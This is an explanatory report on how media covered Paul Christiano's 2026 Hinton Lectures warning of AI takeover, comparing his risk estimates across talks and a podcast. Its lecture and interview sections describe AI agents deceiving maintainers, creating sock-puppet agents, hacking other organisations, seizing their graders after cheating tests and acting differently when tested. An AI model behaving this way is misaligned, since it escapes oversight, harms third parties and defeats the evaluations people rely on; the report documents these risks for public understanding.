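# How the world's media reported Paul Christiano's November 2026 warning of an AI takeover

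## Who is Paul Christiano, and what were the Hinton Lectures?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. On 9, 10 and 11 November 2026 he gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto on the risks of AI. He opened by telling the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted in *Driverless* (2026) by the Canadian journalist Paul Wells. News outlets in several countries then reported the warning, but they differed on how likely a takeover was, how soon it could happen and sometimes who had given the warning.

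Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, roughly as humans do now, and nobody can stop them. He said that anyone who tried, whether an audience member or Donald Trump, would have about as much success as one private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano also thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but his definition covers only control, so the probability of a takeover is different from the probability of dying in one.

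Two other words come up constantly. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. A mundane case would be a coding program that earns its reward in training by passing tests, and learns to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. (One of the first people to comment under a statement Christiano published in September asked what that word means. He had used it there without defining it.)

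### From OpenAI to the US government

Christiano has been writing and speaking about alignment for more than a decade. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a group that included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

During those years he did his best-known work, co-inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, a scoring program learns from their choices which answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. RLHF is a large part of why chatbots answer questions helpfully instead of merely continuing the user's text. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist after whom the lectures are named, told reporters in October that RLHF had made the public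 release of today's chatbots possible and had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Scott (2026) reported the remark in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, for the Canadian technology site BetaKit.

After OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that he still runs. His research there is on "white-box" analysis, which means studying the inner workings of a neural network and not just its answers. He then became technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and is now a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In both places he worked on testing the most advanced AI models, including for abilities relevant to national security. He has served under two administrations.

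Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would manage to make it safe. That history probably helps explain why editors thought a change in his tone was news.

### The board seat and the September statement

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds a significant share of it, but the two have separate boards. Christiano is a full member of the foundation's board, and he can attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Most people just say "the OpenAI board", as Christiano did in the title of his statement.

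He also joined the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company, and it can halt a model's release under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Christiano kept his post as a government adviser, so the foundation noted that he would recuse himself in that role from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

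Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave his reasons on 9 September. He had come to believe that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and he put rough percentages on it in a footnote. He did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to bring that risk down to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rose to the occasion. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify. (Some fellow researchers objected to his taking the seat all the same.)

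The argument behind Christiano's warning starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of that research within 18 months. Christiano was less sure, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, better AI means more and better automated researchers, which in turn make better AI. This loop could stall because discoveries get harder to make or because there are too few computer chips. Christiano thought the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, he wrote, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He believed this would lead to superintelligence.

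He also worried about how developers train AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers use reinforcement learning, which pushes an agent to collect as much reward as it can. (RLHF is one form, in which the reward comes from people's judgements.) An agent trained this way might find that undermining human control, gathering resources and covering its tracks all help it achieve goals that are only correlated with reward. Researchers had long thought this possible in theory, and Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown it was more than theoretical.

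Fast automated progress would make alignment harder to solve just as the consequences of failure grew worse. Christiano expected that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, they would permanently lose control of it. If that happens, he wrote, "then most people could die". He thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, developers could do a good deal on their own by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about risk, and working towards shared standards.

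The sentence about deaths follows two "if" conditions and uses the word "could". The next morning Semafor quoted it as "Most people could die", with a capital M and without either condition. The item mentioned the loss of control just beforehand, so an attentive reader could infer part of what was missing. The shortening was mild, but it came two months before the lectures, when Semafor was quoting a short written text that anyone could check.

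### Three evenings in Toronto

The AI Safety Foundation, a registered Canadian charity that aims to improve public and scientific understanding of AI's catastrophic risks, organises the Hinton Lectures. Hinton founded the series together with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto body that studies risk in the financial sector. According to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, which previewed the 2025 edition, they wanted to demystify AI for the public and give people an open place to discuss it. The lecturer that year was Owain Evans, who spoke about AI systems that deceive people or sabotage their work. Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™* counts Evans's series as the second, which makes Christiano's the third. (Wells calls it the second, a slip that changes nothing else in his account.)

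A four-person committee nominates the lecturers: Hinton, Beth Barnes of the AI evaluation group METR, the Toronto researcher Roger Grosse, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The AI Safety Foundation announced Christiano as the lecturer on 5 October. The Canadian insurer Manulife (2026) announced the same day that it would be the presenting partner for 2026 and 2027. In *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), the foundation lists itself and the Global Risk Institute as founding partners and the telecommunications company TELUS as evening sponsor.

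The talks ran from 6:00 to 7:30 each evening at the John W. H. Bassett Theatre in downtown Toronto. People could buy a ticket for each night or follow online, and the foundation has posted recordings of all three nights on its website and on YouTube. Reporters who weren't there could therefore hear the exact words, live or afterwards.

Every evening began with a lecture by Christiano, and the futurist Sínead Bovell moderated the conversation that followed.

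- **Monday 9 November, "AI alignment: What's working and what's not".** Hinton introduced Christiano, who spoke about what the recent behaviour of AI systems reveals about the difficulty of alignment. Colin Raffel, a University of Toronto professor who also does research at the AI company Hugging Face, and Alexey Rubtsov of the Global Risk Institute joined the panel.
- **Tuesday 10 November, "Staying in control of self-improving AI".** The subject was AI that speeds up its own development, and whether human oversight can keep pace. The panellists were Jodie Wallis, Manulife's chief AI officer, and Jesslyn Dymond, who works on responsible use of data and AI at TELUS.
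- **Wednesday 11 November, "Governing transformative AI".** Christiano turned to scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. Hinton then sat down with Bovell for a conversation, and the two took a few questions from the audience.

Hinton, then, was the host. He was on stage on the first and last nights, but he did not give any of the lectures.

### The "godfather of AI"

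Geoffrey Hinton was also by far the most famous person on the programme. He is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who also worked for Google. He spent decades on artificial neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units that learn as training adjusts the strength of the connections. The approach was unfashionable for a long time, but today's chatbots are very large neural networks.

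Hinton shared the Turing Award for 2018, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Journalists began calling them the "godfathers of AI" because so much of the current technology descends from their work. In the singular, the nickname nearly always means Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's biography of him and the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) now use it too. He left Google in 2023, amid much publicity, and began warning the public about AI in earnest. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

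### A season of warnings

By November, Christiano's audience had already heard several reports of AI models hacking into other organisations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during internal testing. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations, also during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press explainer, notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Still, the incidents gave reporters concrete examples of a danger that had until then been mostly hypothetical.

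Several insiders spoke up within about two weeks in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage of building a model in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Christiano's statement appeared the day after the resignation. At about the same time, Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

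On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that AI agents working together in a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes a three-part plan for slowing the industry down, the first part of which Anthropic committed to whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI also wanted a slowdown. On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" (The Canadian Press, *AI’s dangers ‘real and imminent,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells UN*, 2026).

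These predictions differed. Coxon and Hinton gave odds of extinction, while Amodei gave a conditional warning about control of the internet, over a much shorter period. Experts had no settled view. As Veiga put it in mid-September, there was no widely accepted estimate of how soon any such catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one was. That same weekend, President Trump played down the need for government checks on AI but conceded that some regulation was necessary.

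Christiano gave another timescale when he and Hinton met reporters on 7 October to promote the lectures. He said there was "a real chance" that within something like six to 18 months the world would be dealing with AI systems that humanity would find very hard to defeat if those systems wanted to escape human control or fight people openly. Scott's report included that condition. The remark was a forecast of what AI would be able to do by some point between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2028, whereas the three-year timescale he gave at the theatre a month later was for an actual takeover.

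## What did Christiano say, and which probabilities did he give?

Christiano opened the first lecture, on Monday 9 November, with what he called the most important sentence, which was about a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The AI Safety Foundation published the lecture as video, not text, so the wording in print comes from journalists. Wells quotes the opening at greatest length. Shorter extracts appear in *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026, Forbes Australia), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs 2026, Newsweek) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger 2026, Gizmodo).

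Where these accounts overlap, they differ by a word here and there. Wells has "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", for example, and Field has "meaningful risks even in" the same period. That is about what one would expect from several people typing up the same speech, and none of the differences touches a probability or a deadline. (Gibbs puts the first lecture on Tuesday, as does the line under Wells's headline. Wells's own text correctly has Monday.)

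### "High risk" and the coin flip

Right after the opening sentence, Christiano defined a takeover in terms of control and called it a terrible situation. He said some of the deaths he thought reasonably likely could come after the takeover, if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Even if people survived, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". He gave no percentage for the deaths, so readers cannot calculate a person's chance of dying from these remarks.

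How high is a high risk? Christiano said that was hard to say, according to Wells, and then gave a figure with a condition on it. The longest version of that sentence is in Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, for the technology site Futurism. If developers followed the most rapid trajectory and built AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can", Christiano said, the world would be looking at "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". (Wilkins's article also credits Christiano with another researcher's words, so it is a poor guide to the lecture as a whole. Wells and Dellinger both quote the coin flip too, though.)

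The condition covers both speed and ease. Building AI in the easiest way presumably means leaving out safeguards that take time or effort, so the coin-flip odds apply to a race in which developers take few precautions. The three-year horizon comes from Wells and Dellinger, who both add it in their own words next to the quotation.

Christiano does not expect that race to happen in its purest form. Dellinger reports him saying that companies like OpenAI will not build as fast as they can, and Wells reports that he hopes governments will slow them sharply. He still said that "even with realistic policy responses, the risk remains exceptionally high," but gave no number for that case. If he expects at least some restraint and thinks it helps, his overall estimate must be below 50%, but none of these accounts reports him giving an overall percentage in Toronto.

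He then told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He also saw a meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. He said the past three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely, because they had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad".

Field retells one of the incidents Christiano used to explain the problem. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude was trying to complete a challenge and posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A human maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the malicious request was reasonable. Field adds that it broke into the maintainer's email.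 The incident was small, but it involved deception and working around human oversight, behaviour that would also matter in a takeover.

Christiano ended this part of the lecture by clarifying that he was saying "within the next three years" and that "much of the risk is further out", though there was also material risk in the immediate future. So he thinks a takeover could happen within six to 12 months, but he did not say that he expected one by then.

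### What he added on Tuesday

The next evening he repeated that there was a high risk within three years, but now said there was "material risk even within the next six to 18 months", Scott (2026) reported for BetaKit in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. The upper limit of 18 months was six months longer than the period he had given the day before. It is hard to conclude much from this, because he gave no probability for either period, and a risk that is meaningful over 12 months will be at least as large over 18.

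Scott's report better explains Christiano's reasoning. Christiano said that AI could not keep advancing at its current pace indefinitely, but that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. He thought another ten years of progress was reasonably likely, and that the loop of AI improving AI could also make progress accelerate rapidly.

His main example was mathematics, where he argued that the advances AI brought about in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He called this an extremely alarming warning shot for many people and said the natural question was what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that a shortage of computing power holds it back more. But it gets far more attention and investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic both want to automate their own research.

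### The podcast: nearer 10% than 1%

Christiano was more specific in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026) noted in the Next Web article *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the views of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

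Christiano told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become a pretty severe one "even over the next 6-12 months". Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity in that time, and Christiano said yes. When Patel asked how large the risk was, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year".

This is the closest Christiano came in November to giving an overall one-year estimate, and it is loose because he was choosing between two round numbers a factor of ten apart. The "about 10%" in Constantin's headline is a fair summary, but Christiano could have given the same answer if his private figure were 7% or 15%.

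He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved "full speed ahead" without precautions that would significantly slow them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers continue on their current trajectory.

That last figure is the probability of building superintelligence, not of a takeover. Patel's introduction describes the superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government, but that still only describes what it could do. Christiano does closely link the two events, however. He thought it quite likely that people would lose control of their AI systems at some point during a rapid run-up to superintelligence. According to Patel's summary, he also thinks no single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

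The podcast figures are reasonably consistent. If a takeover within the year could only happen through superintelligence, and "full speed ahead" means not slowing down, then the full-speed risk of a takeover is at most one in three. If superintelligence led to a takeover within the year 60% of the time (a figure invented for illustration), the risk would be 60% of a third, or 20%, which is significantly more than 10%.

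The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the conversation in his commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano was not confident that AI that could overthrow a government was three, six or 12 months away, but he thought it plausible enough that finding out was an urgent priority. He also thought it pretty likely that people would need to slow the process in some way, and he asked developers to pause part of their work now. His overall figure for the year is lower than his figure for development at full speed, which makes sense because he takes the possibility of a slowdown seriously.

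### The September footnote

Dellinger's article also includes two older figures, a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of human control within one year and 15% within three. They come from a footnote to the statement Christiano published on 9 September, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He called them "all-things-considered" estimates, meaning overall probabilities that take into account the different ways events may go, including whether companies race or hold back, whether new laws are passed, and whether alignment turns out easier or harder than expected.

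He wrote that the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and showed roughly how big he thought the problem was. They were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". Dellinger kept the gist of this caveat. The caveat matters when comparing September with November, because Christiano had said in advance that the figures might change.

The September figures also cover a slightly different event. Their footnote is attached to a sentence about rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Permanently losing control of AI would be very close to the takeover he described in Toronto, but read strictly, the September figures exclude any loss of control without rapid acceleration. This probably makes little difference over one year, since rapid acceleration is his main worry for the very short term.

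### All the estimates together

The table includes the 7 October remark to reporters about what AI would be able to do, which Scott quoted. Where Christiano gave no number, the last column has his words.

| Date and occasion | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, written statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None (all-things-considered) | 4% |
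| 9 September, written statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None (all-things-considered) | 15% |
| 7 October, press briefing | AI that humanity would find very hard to defeat if it turned on people | Six to 18 months | None stated | "a real chance" |
| 9 November, first lecture | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "high risk" |
| 9 November, first lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" (about 50%) |
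| 9 November, first lecture | AI takeover | Three years, from the context | Realistic policy responses | "exceptionally high" |
| 9 November, first lecture | AI takeover | Six to 12 months | None stated | "meaningful risk" |
| 9 November, first lecture | Many people die | During a takeover or shortly after | A takeover happens | "reasonably likely" |
| 10 November, second lecture | AI takeover | Three years | None stated | "high risk" |
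| 10 November, second lecture | AI takeover | Six to 18 months | None stated | "material risk" |
| 16 November, podcast | AI takeover | Six to 12 months | None stated | "pretty severe risk" |
| 16 November, podcast | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November, podcast | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed without precautions that would significantly slow them | Significantly more than 10% |
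| 16 November, podcast | Superintelligence exists | One year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

The probabilities in the last column are 4%, 10%, 15%, a third and a half. They differ mostly because of differences in the three middle columns, though a reader who looked only at the last column might conclude that Christiano keeps changing his mind.

### How the time horizon changes the number

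A three-year probability includes the first year. If a takeover happens in month eight, it has happened within one year and also within three. The September figures therefore overlap, and nobody should add them together. Subtracting one from the other shows how Christiano spread the risk over time:

- Risk within three years: 15%
- Risk within the first year: 4%
- Risk in the second and third years: 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points

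So 11 of the 15 points, or nearly three quarters of the risk, fall after the first year. This matches his statement in Toronto that much of the risk was further out.

Christiano's figures also imply that the risk grows. They give a 96% chance that the first year passes safely. If it does, the probability of losing control in the following two years is 11 out of 96, or about 11.5%. Spread evenly, that is just under 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first year. A growing risk seems natural for someone who expects AI to keep getting more capable while alignment stays difficult.

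Attaching a number to the wrong deadline can therefore seriously mislead readers. Reporting that Christiano saw a 15% risk within a year, for example, would make his September estimate look nearly four times as large as it was. Leaving out the deadline is almost as bad, because readers couldn't tell whether 4% referred to a year or a lifetime.

### How a condition changes the number

Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if developers take the fastest path. An overall estimate also requires the probability that they take that path and the risk if they don't. Christiano gave neither number, so the ones here are invented to show the method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers take the fastest path, and that the three-year risk averages 20% across all other paths.

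- Fastest path: 30% × 50% = 15%
- Any other path: 70% × 20% = 14%
- Overall risk: 15% + 14% = 29%

A person with these beliefs could say both "a coin flip if we go as fast as possible" and "29% overall" without contradiction. The overall risk would drop to 23% if the chance of the fastest path were only 10%, and rise to 38% if that chance were 60%. It could not fall below 20%, and would reach 50% only if the fastest path were certain.

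By the same method, the coin flip is compatible with September's 15% if Christiano considers an all-out race fairly unlikely. The fastest path contributes half of its own probability to the total. If he gave that path a 10% chance, it would contribute 5 points, and the other paths would contribute the remaining 10, at an average risk of about 11%. If he gave it a 30% chance, it would account for all 15 points and leave no risk on the other paths, which clashes with his remark about realistic policy responses. The two figures therefore don't show that his estimate more than tripled in two months.

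The phrase "high risk" does not show it either, because people judge a risk partly by how much harm it could do, and an AI takeover would affect everyone. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 15% chance of collapsing within three years would call that a high risk and close the bridge.

### Did he raise his estimate?

Christiano probably raised his estimate between September and November. The best comparison is between his two one-year figures, since both are overall estimates of roughly the same event. He said 4% in September and nearer 10% than 1% in November.

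The calendar could explain a very small part of the difference. The year he was talking about in November began about two months later than the one in September, so it dropped two months of relatively low risk and added two months from the riskier period that followed. If the September risk is spread evenly within the first year and within the next two years, this shift raises 4% to about 4.3%.

The loose wording is a better reason to doubt that Christiano's estimate had risen. By subtraction, 4% is closer to 1% than to 10%, so his November answer looks like an increase. But people choosing between 1% and 10% often think in multiples, and 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Someone who still believed 4% could just about have given the same answer, though it would be an odd way to put it, especially as Christiano immediately used 10% as the baseline for his full-speed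 estimate.

Christiano's other remarks also suggest that he thought the risk had risen. He told Patel that these possibilities had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and said the risk over the next six to 12 months had moved from hypothetical to severe. He also had new evidence to react to. By 7 October he was telling reporters that AI had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a month, most of it since his September statement. On the podcast he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced, according to Constantin, along with a finding by the evaluation group METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, presents Christiano's November predictions as one of two prominent reactions to METR's report on how AI is speeding up AI research.

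Christiano has not given a new overall figure for three years to compare with 15%, but his words suggest that it also went up. If he now puts the risk in the first year near 10%, and at least half of the three-year risk still comes after that year, the three-year figure would be at least 20%. That 20% is an inference from two loose remarks made a week apart, not an estimate he gave, and "much" need not mean half.

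## Which outlets reported the warning, and what did they work from?

Journalists first covered the Toronto lectures, mostly between 11 and 16 November. A second wave of coverage followed Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Christiano, published on 16 November, which gave them a new figure to report. Some journalists had listened to Christiano, while others had only read an article by somebody who had. A few had done both or didn't make clear which they had done.

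### After the lectures

The earliest article found is Gibbs's first piece for the American magazine Newsweek. It went online at 8:19 on Wednesday morning, Toronto time, about 37 hours after the end of the lecture it quotes. The short article consists of a few sentences from Monday's lecture and two from Christiano's September statement. Newsweek called it a developing story and promised to update it, but the page was last changed eight seconds after publication, according to its timestamps.

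Scott's report for BetaKit followed about six hours later and dealt mainly with the second lecture. It also included a prediction from the October briefing for reporters, which Scott had attended. Christiano had said there that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

Thursday 12 November was the busiest day. Newsweek again published first, at 5:50 in the morning, about ten hours after the last lecture ended. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) moved on to the second and third evenings. Christiano had argued that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether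 AI was causing the trouble or the government or a technology company was abusing it. He also said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

By early afternoon Wells had sent subscribers his newsletter, which quoted the lectures at length. Dellinger's article appeared on the American technology site Gizmodo at 4:24 pm, with the YouTube recording embedded. The British newspaper The Telegraph also ran a story that day, about a warning Hinton was going to give European politicians in Dublin.

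On Friday the Danish tabloid B.T. retold The Telegraph's report under a headline that means "Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Further down in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, Sanganee (2026) explained that Hinton's warning drew on lectures by Christiano. On Saturday Field wrote about both men for Forbes Australia. About 12 hours later, the Pakistani news site Daily The Patriot published *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026), a short item that also put Hinton first.

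The French programmers' site Developpez.com also picked up the story, in *Un membre du conseil d'administration d'OpenAI craint qu'une « prise de pouvoir »*. The full headline says an OpenAI board member fears an AI takeover of society is now only months away and warns of possible human extinction. Wilkins's article for Futurism came out on Monday 16 November, a week after the first lecture and the same day as the podcast. It still belongs to the first wave because Wilkins wrote only about the lectures.

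### The podcast, and then CNN

Patel's interview lasts 99 minutes and comes with a transcript, which made it much easier to quote than a lecture on video. Constantin had an article on the technology site The Next Web by the following afternoon. She evidently used the transcript, because her quotations match it word for word and even reproduce the chance of superintelligence as "1/3", in digits. (The article's web address mentions the Hinton Lectures and not the podcast, so it may have started out as a story about the lectures.)

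The financial news site EconoTimes followed on 18 November with *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), which presented an estimate from the podcast alongside one from Toronto. The article stated clearly that the two estimates covered different periods and that the larger one depended on what AI companies did.

The CNN presenter Anderson Cooper then interviewed Christiano on television in late November, probably on the 24th. Jack Hopkins wrote in a newsletter of 7 December, *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026), that the interview had taken place 13 days earlier.

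Cooper began by reading Christiano's words from Toronto back to him, including the remark about an AI accident and the high risk of a takeover within three years. Christiano stood by them. He was careful to say he was speaking as a researcher and a citizen, much as he had told Patel he was speaking privately.

He then largely repeated the argument from his September statement, about AI that improves AI and training that rewards high scores. He said there could be billions of AI systems, each better than the best human at nearly everything, including hacking and biology, and that a system pursuing a high score might seize control of the scoring.

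His example was a July incident in which an OpenAI model cheated on a test, concluded that it would probably be punished, and carried out a cyber operation to take over the computers grading it. OpenAI caught the model and regained control. Christiano worried that a system might learn from being caught that it needed to get away with cheating next time, and to keep getting away with it for weeks or months.

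This is presumably the Hugging Face break-in, though it would be hard to recognise from the Danish version. Sanganee reported that OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet, gained administrator access to Hugging Face and discussed how to hide their tampering with log files, but did not mention grading or punishment. Both versions could be accurate, since they may cover different parts of the incident.

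Cooper also raised objections, including a chipmaker's argument that AI is only software and that companies have every incentive to behave well. Christiano replied that people do not know exactly what is happening inside these systems. He agreed that competition with China was the most credible reason to keep racing, but said that developers could not currently stop an adversary from stealing what they built. Most articles in the first wave had reported his claims without anyone asking him to defend them.

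Hopkins's account is good evidence that the interview took place and of what it covered, but it is less reliable on the exact words. He wrote it as an Agatha Christie mystery, with a weapon, clues and five suspects, and mostly paraphrased. He also says in one line that he watched the interview twice and in another that he watched it three times.

### The coverage day by day

| Date | Outlet | Country and language | Headline | Speaker named | Apparent source |
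|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Gibbs, Newsweek | US, English | "AI accident is most likely reason you will die, warns OpenAI board member" | Christiano | First lecture |
| 11 November | Scott, BetaKit | Canada, English | "AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says" | Christiano | Second lecture and October briefing |
| 12 November | Gibbs, Newsweek | US, English | "Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments" | Christiano | Second and third lectures |
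| 12 November | Wells, newsletter | Canada, English | "Driverless" | Christiano | Lectures |
| 12 November | The Telegraph | UK, English | Link text includes "godfather of AI to warn ministers" | Hinton and Christiano, judging by B.T. | Remarks by Hinton, and the lectures |
| 12 November | Dellinger, Gizmodo | US, English | "… Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely Thing to Kill Them" | Christiano | Video of the first lecture |
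| 12 November or later (inferred) | Developpez.com | France, French | OpenAI board member fears AI "takeover" is only months away (translated, shortened) | Christiano | Probably Gizmodo |
| 13 November | Sanganee, B.T. | Denmark, Danish | Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years (translated) | Hinton, then Christiano | The Telegraph |
| 14 November | Field, Forbes Australia | Australia, English | "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell …" | Hinton and Christiano | First lecture |
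| 14 November | Daily The Patriot | Pakistan, English | "AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years …" | Hinton, then Christiano | Uncredited, probably other outlets |
| 16 November | Wilkins, Futurism | US, English | "OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be 'Dead or Enslaved' in One Year" | Christiano | Gizmodo and the video |
| 16 November | Patel, podcast | US, English | "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" | Christiano | His own interview |
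| 17 November | Constantin, The Next Web | Europe, English | "OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%" | Christiano | Podcast, with the lectures as background |
| 18 November | EconoTimes | Country unclear, English | "Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% …" | Christiano | Podcast and lectures, perhaps through other outlets |
| About 24 November | CNN | US, English | Television interview | Christiano | Cooper's own interview |
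| 7 December | Hopkins, newsletter | US, English | "He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim" | Christiano | CNN interview |

The table lists what web searches in English, French and Danish found, so it has large gaps. Nobody looked for articles in German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi or Russian, or worked through the news agencies or the big national newspapers. The table therefore can't show whether a particular paper ignored the lectures, or what percentage of coverage contained a mistake.

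This list probably also leans towards smaller outlets. The Telegraph's story turned up only because Sanganee credited it, and the details of the CNN interview come from one man's newsletter. If two outlets this well known appear only at second hand, others are probably missing.

There are no audience figures either. Gizmodo's article had drawn 11 comments and Newsweek's two articles none, but comment counts are a very poor guide to how many people read an article, let alone how many saw only the headline. One television interview may have reached more people than everything else in the table combined.

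### Who copied from whom

Gibbs, Scott, Wells, Dellinger and Field all appear to have worked from the lectures themselves. They credit no other outlet for Christiano's remarks, and nearly all of them include material that the others lack. Gibbs includes the passage about human allies, Wells the full definition of a takeover, and Field Christiano's phrase "sock puppets", for false online identities like the one the Claude agent created. Their quotations also differ slightly in wording, and someone pasting from another article would normally keep the same words.

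The recordings let journalists so far from Toronto do this. Wells and Dellinger illustrated their articles with screenshots from the video, and Field used photographs supplied by the AI Safety Foundation. Dellinger also quoted posts on X by two other researchers. His link to one of those posts contains a tracking tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it provides, so he or an editor may have found the post using ChatGPT.

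Gizmodo then became a source for others. Gibbs and Wells both quoted the sentence about the AI accident with "I think" at the start, but Dellinger left those words out. Wilkins also left them out and credited the quotation to Gizmodo.

Despite this, Wilkins's article was probably not a rewrite, meaning a news item based on another outlet's report without checking the original speech. He linked to the recording and quoted the coin-flip sentence at greater length than Dellinger had, so he or a colleague had presumably gone back to the video for that part. Even so, he attributed to Christiano a quotation that Dellinger had correctly credited to someone else.

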